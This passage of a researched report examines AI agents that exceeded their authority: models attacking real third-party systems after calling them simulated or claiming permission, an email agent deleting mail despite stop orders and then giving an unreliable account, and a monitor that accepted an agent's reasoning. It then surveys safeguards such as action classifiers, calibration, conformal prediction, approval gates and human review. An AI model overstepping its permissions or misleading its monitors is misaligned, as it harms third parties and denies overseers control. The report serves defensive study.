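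The model changed its behaviour only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation, the model never tried to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to put the package. This is better than ignoring the evidence, but real situations rarely come with such a clear statement, and an agent that needs one will often act before it gets one.

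An instruction's position also mattered. When the researchers inserted a message from the user limiting the task to the named systems, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When the same message came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found it in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The effect is a concern for long tasks, where an agent may take hundreds of steps after its last instruction.

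Researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, these tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. This would fit earlier experiments where a model's internal state held information that its answers contradicted. However, the tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

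None of this settles whether Mythos 5 was dishonest. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. Either way, the model's stated view of its situation was a poor guide for an overseer, both to the evidence it had and to what it would do next.

### A mistake about permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error in an exercise to find hidden data. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, and when it failed to find the data, it attacked the real company's website. It recognized that the company was real, and said so in 89% of its answers when researchers asked. In 75% of its answers, it also said that it had permission.

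Researchers reran parts of this transcript too, with different additions.

| Addition to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so evidence of this made no difference. Evidence about permission had a large effect, and most of the reruns that continued after the site's notice only read data. Unprompted doubts about who owned the system, or whether the model had permission, appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns.

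Asking the model once was not enough either. In one exchange, Opus 4.7 put the probability that it had authorisation at 95%, reasoning that it was taking part in an exercise with a defined target. But whenever the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded that it did not. A check based only on the first answer would have let the attack through. Requiring the model to name whoever gave permission might have stopped it.

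### Agents that stopped, or tried to

The third model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, did more to check its situation. After its target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens (units of text, each roughly a short word) testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original run. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

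It then broke into an outside system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and, unprompted, stopped attacking it. In July, Anthropic had cited this as a hopeful sign that newer models respond better.

The reruns are less encouraging, because when they started from the point where the model had recognised the company, it stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic can't tell whether it would have stopped eventually. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about 43% of runs would stop within a hundred actions. But if the model had no inclination to stop in most runs, those runs might never stop.

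The model quit much more often when it had a clear way to do so. In another set of reruns, researchers changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why the environment had failed. It then quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. In reruns from the later point where it was deliberating about the internet, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

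In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, correctly recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort. Another fault in the set-up stopped the abort command from working, so the model had no way to quit. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also searched for other routes and broke into a third party's machine. The model had judged its ability correctly but was wrong about what it was permitted to do, and every time researchers asked, it said it was authorised.

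### The monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor uses another Claude model, Opus 4.8, and a second filter to check transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed the incident. The monitor had read Mythos 5's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

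When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%, although the actions were the same in both cases. A second model had seen strong evidence of a real attack but deferred to the attacker's account of it. A monitor that trusts a model's account is therefore only partly an external check.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor only partly solves the problem, though. It would have exposed the other incident but concealed the research model's, where the monitor caught the attack because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. When given only the actions and results, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the harm was hard to see from those alone.

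### What training may have contributed

Anthropic did not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause. One possible contributor is that models spend much of their training in simulated environments. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model with that history may lean towards the same conclusion whenever it is unsure.

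Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and its choice of which to release probably mattered too. The first version was trained partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and on those tasks it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second version's training left those tasks out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between training runs.

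The company now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later comparison, a version of the model with more of this kind of training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. The developers had kept the version that asked less and seemed more useful, which is close to the selection effect in the theory of confidence gates. But the two versions differed in more than one way, so it isn't clear how much the penalty for questions contributed.

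Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show whether they would mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

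### From cases to rates

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its security tests had targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Unlike Anthropic in its tests, AISI had given the agents internet access deliberately.

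The agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Mythos 5's rate was 21%, whereas Anthropic's July review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

Neither figure measures how often agents misjudge their situation in general. AISI ran one hard security challenge repeatedly with the developers' misuse filters switched off, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's count covers a large mix of tests, most of which may never have given a model a reason to go further. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. A second search, starting from about 481 million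 transcripts, found no other case as serious. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently.

Some cases may also go unnoticed. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Adding up the known cases would also be misleading, because they involved different failures. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out this difference in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. A good transcript can show how an error happened, which a rate can't.

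### A lost instruction and a misread crash

An agent can also misjudge what it is allowed to do because it has lost the instruction that set the limit. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to a real email account. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes Yue's instruction to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until Yue said so.

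The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the software appears to have dropped the instruction to wait when it compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails and continued despite messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

Those weeks of good behaviour were evidence that could justify some trust in the agent. But the test inbox was too small to trigger the failure, so the record didn't apply to the new task, and nothing about the request would have warned Yue of this.

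Afterwards Yue asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". If the agent had lost the instruction, this account can't be accurate. It may have just agreed with what the question suggested. Its reply is no better evidence of the cause than Mythos 5's statements about a simulation were.

Compression doesn't always make judgement worse. When the software compressed Mythos 5's context for the second time, the share of answers that acknowledged a possible real-world impact rose from near zero to about 40%. The summary may have left out some of the model's earlier arguments for carrying on. In both cases, automatic compression changed the agent's view of what it was doing without anyone deciding that it should.

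A system can misread a situation without using language or anything like rationalisation. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, since a stationary car can block traffic or cause another crash. The Cruise car was able to pull over, and its designers had authorised it to, but doing so was dangerous only because a person was under the car. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash. An agent on a computer can often pause safely while it asks for help, but a car in traffic has to choose between two actions that could each do harm, so its designers can't tell it to stop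 whenever it is unsure.

### Overstepping in controlled tests

Measuring how often agents exceed their permission requires giving many agents the same opportunities to do so. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. For each task, they listed actions that the user had not authorised. The software didn't block these actions, and the agent could always finish the task without them.

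In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose an error in code and lets it consult an online forum. An agent that posts a question there from the user's account has overstepped, even if it then finds the right fix. The agent can ask a simulated user for guidance at any time. This user rejects proposals that go too far but doesn't volunteer where the limits are.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three kinds of agent software, over 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best setup to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

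Skill and reasoning effort made little difference to how often agents took unauthorised actions. Among the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included one, almost the same as the overall rate. More reasoning effort lowered the rate only from 19.3% to 19.1%. Agents that think for longer may notice a limit they would have missed, but they can also find a justification for ignoring it, as Mythos 5 did.

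Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. In 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs when the pressure was harmless in origin, and in 17.6% when it came from a malicious instruction planted in their environment. This may be because developers train models to resist planted instructions, while ordinary pressure to do a little more looks like part of the task.

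Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking caused the improvement, because some tasks may make the limits more obvious and so prompt both a question and more careful behaviour. Even if asking explained the whole difference, making every agent ask would only bring the overall rate down to about 14%, since an agent can ask a sensible question about one step and still overstep on another.

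Models differed widely in how often they consulted the user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That rate applies only to tasks like those in the study, which the researchers built around situations where agents had already gone wrong. Everyday requests probably contain fewer such situations. However, the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, and they limited each task to five minutes. The momentum effect in Anthropic's reruns suggests that agents could overstep more often in longer tasks.

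### How often deployed agents ask for help

The best evidence from everyday work comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied how people used the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Part of the study covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it.

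This is some evidence of useful self-assessment in real work. The agent may have asked more on harder tasks because it detected their difficulty, or because complicated requests leave more for a user to decide. The reasons for stopping suggest that both contributed.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
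| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. Most of the others were requests for a preference or missing information, so the number of questions an agent asks is weak evidence of whether it recognises the limits of its authority.

Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The study counted the times Claude stopped, but not the times it should have stopped and didn't, which are the ones that lead to incidents. The most common reason users interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these interruptions probably happened because Claude hadn't asked a question it should have, but the data can't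 show how many.

A Claude model classified why Claude had stopped and how complex each task was, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions. The researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

In the same study, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Some of the questions that users answered may therefore have been unnecessary.

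As users gained experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without approving each action. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. They had moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong, which works only if they notice the problem in time.

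Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still roughly 8,000 actions. People were involved in 67% of actions on complex work, compared with 87% on the simplest, so more depends on the agent choosing to ask when the task is hard.

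## Technical checks that do not rely on the system's word

An external check can stop an agent that doesn't realise it should stop, without relying on the agent's account of itself. But the check has to rely on something else, so an overseer who chooses a check is also choosing what to trust. A reviewing model may have poor judgement, past tasks may not resemble future ones, and a person may put a dangerous action on the safe list.

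### A reviewer that doesn't read the agent's reasons

The most direct substitute for relying on an agent's judgement is to have another model review its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that runs on a separate model and reviews Claude Code's actions. It sees only the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, much as Mythos 5's talk of a simulation persuaded a monitor.

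The classifier doesn't see the results of commands either, because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. So if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic tried including both the agent's messages and the results, but the classifier then did worse at catching agents that overstepped. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

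The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it before making a final decision.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These figures come from 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside. The reasoning stage removes nearly all the false alarms. But it can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

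In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may say "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without meaning to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Hiding the agent's reasoning can't prevent this error, because the ambiguity is in the user's words.

More information can help if it doesn't come from the agent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier project facts, such as whether the project's code was public, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

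*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to a help system for supercomputer users. The component that judges whether a search found enough information never receives the model's answer. An AI judge then audits the system's diagnosis of each failure, but can overturn a diagnosis only when it can test the evidence independently.

### Correcting confidence with past results

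A calibrator keeps the agent's confidence signals but corrects them using a record of what happened. One of the simplest methods, temperature scaling, turns a confidence c into a corrected figure c′ by the rule

c′ / (1 − c′) = [c / (1 − c)]^(1/T).

The developer chooses the temperature, T, that makes the corrected figures best fit past outcomes. If T is 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

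Temperature scaling can't do much for an agent that usually fails, because no temperature turns an estimate above 50% into one below it. Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues used on GPT's estimates, can also multiply the odds by a constant. For example, a constant of 1/9 turns odds of 3 to 1 (75%) into 1 to 3 (25%). Both methods normally keep the tasks in the same order, so they can't improve AUROC. Improving it requires more information about each task.

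In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) use the whole run to estimate the chance of success. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, takes the probability the model gave each word or word fragment it wrote and computes 48 features from these probabilities, such as how much confidence fluctuates within a step, how it changes between steps, and how high it is at the start and end. A logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a chance of success. A reduced version sets many of the weights to zero.

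The method uses a simple model because labelled agent runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 training runs, it had lower average error than neural networks and other more complex models, and its results varied much less.

The table compares the reduced version with two alternatives on SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (very hard questions written by experts). The rescaled figures start from the average probability the model assigned to the words in its last step.

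| | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On HLE, the calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, while AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The calibrator had probably learned mainly that the agent usually fails on HLE. This would stop the agent from acting with false confidence, but it gives little help in finding the few answers that are right. On GPQA and SimpleQA, the method also clearly improved how well right answers could be told from wrong ones.

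The advantage can disappear when the tasks change. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions. But one trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE. Its AUROC there was 0.645, nearly the same as that of the calibrator trained on HLE itself, so it ranked the answers about as well but gave them the wrong probabilities.

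A difference in task difficulty could produce this pattern. Suppose a steady final step is three times as common in successful runs as in failed ones. If half of all runs succeed, a run with a steady final step has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of success. If only 10% of runs succeed, its odds are 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. A calibrator trained on the easier tasks would still estimate 75% on the harder ones. Zhang, Xiong and Wu instead suggest that multiple-choice questions lead to different patterns of reasoning, which may also contribute.

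Training on more varied tasks helps somewhat. A calibrator trained on seven pooled sets of questions had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, compared with 0.142 for a calibrator trained on GAIA itself. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.647 versus 0.686.

The calibrator needs word probabilities, which not every AI company provides, and correct labels for past runs. Here Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels, and it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), later steps in a long task may differ from the steps used for calibration, and good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole run.

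### Conformal prediction

A calibrator gives no guarantee of how far off its figures may be. Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, and it holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, might receive the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The model lists possible actions and assigns each a probability, and the system decides whether to act or ask:

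1. For each of N past cases, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate the user will accept. Call this score q.
3. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. Act if exactly one option is left, and otherwise ask a person.

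Suppose nine past cases have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, and the user accepts a 20% error rate. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth score, 0.60, and the system keeps options with a probability of at least 40%. If the model assigns 50% to the plastic bowl and 42% to the metal bowl, both remain and the robot asks. If it assigns 80% to the plastic bowl, only that option remains and the robot acts.

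The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same source as the nine old ones. If it does, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so the score has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. Whenever it is, the correct option is in the set.

In one experiment by Ren and colleagues, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it had only partial information about. The target was 75%, and the robot completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but finished only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution.

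When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards certain answer letters, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the system needed help in 86% of cases, up from 67%. The system made up for the worse model by asking more questions, which works only if the person who answers is reliable, as the researchers assume.

The guarantee also covers all cases together, so the error rate can be higher when the robot acts alone. Suppose the target is 80% and the robot acts alone in 60 cases out of 100. If the correct option is always in the set when it asks for help, all 20 errors fall among those 60 cases, and the robot is wrong a third of the time when nobody is checking.

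### Whole runs and changing conditions

An agent that makes many decisions needs a guarantee that covers the whole sequence. If the set contains the correct action 90% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it will contain the correct action at every step of a six-step plan only 53% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore score a whole plan by its worst step. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) extends this idea to routes of varying length, for agents that follow written directions through a building.

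When the researchers drew the calibration and test routes at random from the same pool, the share of routes covered at every step was, on average, within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated on familiar buildings and tested on new ones, that share fell short of the target in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The stricter method produced larger sets. For one model, the average set at a 90% target contained 6.7 possible moves, compared with 2.6 when the researchers calibrated each step separately.

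Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, adapt the approach to agents that search for documents and call tools. They give each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores as

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ).

Three steps with a risk of 10% each therefore give the run a risk of about 27%. A check on the final answer alone could miss this, because an answer can look fine even though it relies on the wrong document. The system accepts runs below a certain risk and sends the others for further checks or to a person. To set the limit, the developer takes n past runs and finds the highest limit for which

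(1 + accepted runs that failed) / (n + 1)

is no more than the target. With 99 past runs and a target of 5%, the limit may let through at most four failures. With a target of 1% it may let through none, and with fewer than 99 runs no limit qualifies at all, so the system can't accept anything.

The 5% here is the number of accepted runs that fail, divided by the number of all runs. If the system accepts only a fifth of runs, up to a quarter of those could fail without exceeding the target. An average can also hide danger in one part of an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) proposes a separate limit for each kind of field in a tool call, which would let an overseer be stricter about a payment's recipient than about its description.

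All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the old ones, and researchers have tried to relax this assumption. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past cases similar to the new one. Another option is to adjust the threshold as results arrive. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on limiting what AI agents spend, describes a threshold calibrated on short conversations and applied to long ones. It was supposed to cover 90% of cases but covered 98.8%, so it rejected work needlessly. Regular updates brought coverage back to 90.0%. But updates need prompt and accurate results, and an unnoticed error would count as a success.

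### Track records and the rule of three

An overseer can also ignore confidence and simply count failures. Suppose an agent has completed n independent runs without one. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

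For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the overseer can therefore say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

The autonomy this justifies depends on how much damage a failure would do. Under the formula for when to act, if a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act alone only if it fails less than 1% of the time.

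| Loss from a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 29 |
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 299 |
| 999 times the gain | 0.1% | 2,995 |

An overseer could widen an agent's autonomy in steps that follow this table, starting with actions that are easy to undo. A single failure should slow the process but need not end it. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and roughly 170 more runs without a failure would bring it back below 1%.

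The runs must be independent. If 300 tasks come from ten customers and the agent either works or fails for all of a customer's tasks, the record amounts to ten observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%. The runs must also resemble the work that follows, which Summer Yue's test inbox did not. A new model, a new tool or a change to the instructions can make the old record irrelevant, so an agent updated every month may never complete 2,995 runs on one version.

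A perfect test record is weaker evidence of reliability when the agent was picked from many candidates. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If a company tests 20 such agents this way, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. The company should test the winner again before trusting it.

### A simple monitor and a safe fallback

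A track record is weak evidence about failures that are too rare to have happened yet. Engineers who build aircraft and other safety-critical machines often limit what such a failure can do, an approach called runtime assurance. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described one version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor switches to a simpler controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, before the machine reaches a state from which the simpler one couldn't recover. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which paired a new flight controller with a secondary one based on the older 747.

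Suppose a warehouse robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second. From top speed it needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. If a monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor should apply the brakes whenever an obstacle is within 1.2 metres. This rule works regardless of why the robot is moving or how confident its planning model is, provided that the distance sensor works, the brakes perform as expected and obstacles don't move towards the robot.

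For an agent that edits a database, the fallback could be to undo a change before it becomes permanent. Suppose the agent makes every change inside a transaction, which the database can cancel as a whole, and a short program counts the affected rows. If the count is above 100, the program cancels the transaction and alerts a person. This limit applies whatever the agent says, provided the agent can't edit the program or reach the database some other way.

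But the monitor can enforce only what its designers can measure. The same program would allow the agent to delete 50 rows from the wrong database, because the row count doesn't show which database the user meant. It is even harder to write a simple test for whether a user has given permission.

The fallback must also be safe in every situation where the monitor might use it. In the Cruise crash, pulling over was not safe. Many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, have no fallback once taken, so the monitor has to intervene beforehand.

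### Approval rules that ignore confidence

Where no automatic fallback exists, an overseer can require approval for an action based on its possible consequences, however confident the agent is. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could cause. It always blocks some actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

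Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar order, with the classifier in place of the person. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files within the project, because developers can see and reverse those edits in the project history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. The classifier is supposed to refuse some categories of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user has asked for them.

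Such rules can limit the damage without an estimate of p. If each action can lose at most $20 and the agent can take ten actions a day, it can lose at most $200 a day, even if every action is wrong. The daily limit is essential because individually harmless actions can add up to a serious loss. For this reason, Huang and Zhou recommend several layers of containment, including spending caps and restrictions on files and networks.

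The weak point of these checks is that someone has to sort the actions and may sort them wrongly. For example, a rule that allows an agent to run Python seems narrow but lets it do almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. By June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules covered entire programming languages. Auto mode now sets aside rules this broad, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of them will never be complete.

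### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A second AI reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same dangerous actions as the first. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the second misses 60% of the actions that get past the first, 6% get past both.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found systematic correlations between different models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) confirmed this for hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time, whereas chance would produce a match about a third of the time on a four-option question.

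Models with shared characteristics made more similar errors, so choosing a reviewer from a different company should help. But the errors of more accurate models were also more strongly correlated, so an organisation that picks the two best models may gain less from the second than it expects.

Correlated errors can severely reduce the value of a larger panel. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of AI judges called *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the standard formula for averaging correlated quantities, n judges whose errors have a correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Nine judges are equivalent to only two if r is about 0.44, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

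This evidence comes mainly from questions with fixed answers. Two models that choose the same wrong answer may still differ in whether they notice a dangerous command, so an overseer needs to measure how often they make the same mistakes on the actual review task. A test suite or a row counter, unlike another language model, is unlikely to miss an error for the same reasons as the agent, though its designers may have overlooked the same case.

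### People as reviewers

Organisations often rely on a person to catch what software misses. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who could program in Python. Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two, contained an error that made the supplied checks fail in two, and contained a hidden defect that the checks didn't detect in two. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not prove the code correct.

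Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 hidden-defect tasks with usable results and missed it in 43. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the final code as 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, at 4.30 versus 4.12 in the opening round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the later one. A gate that relied on the human reviewer's confidence would therefore have let most of the defective code through.

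In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participants did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and they recognised it in 30 of those.

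Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although fixing a defect also takes time. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 cases, though this result is tentative because that group had only six people. The overall catch rate was 39%, but it ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and the researchers had planted the defects, so it shouldn't be treated as a general figure.

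Missed defects also make a track record weaker evidence. If reviewers catch only 39% of failures, 300 runs without a reported failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2.5%, not 1%.

A much larger study looked at approval of individual commands. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them. The comparison probably overstates the classifier's advantage somewhat, because Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers had no code of their own at risk, and the test used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the classifier's main weakness is commands that a user might have authorised.

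The study also shows that a hurried human adds little. The classifier missed 116 commands and the testers caught six of those, so together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If human and classifier misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16, so people and models can also tend to miss the same things.

### The price of a check

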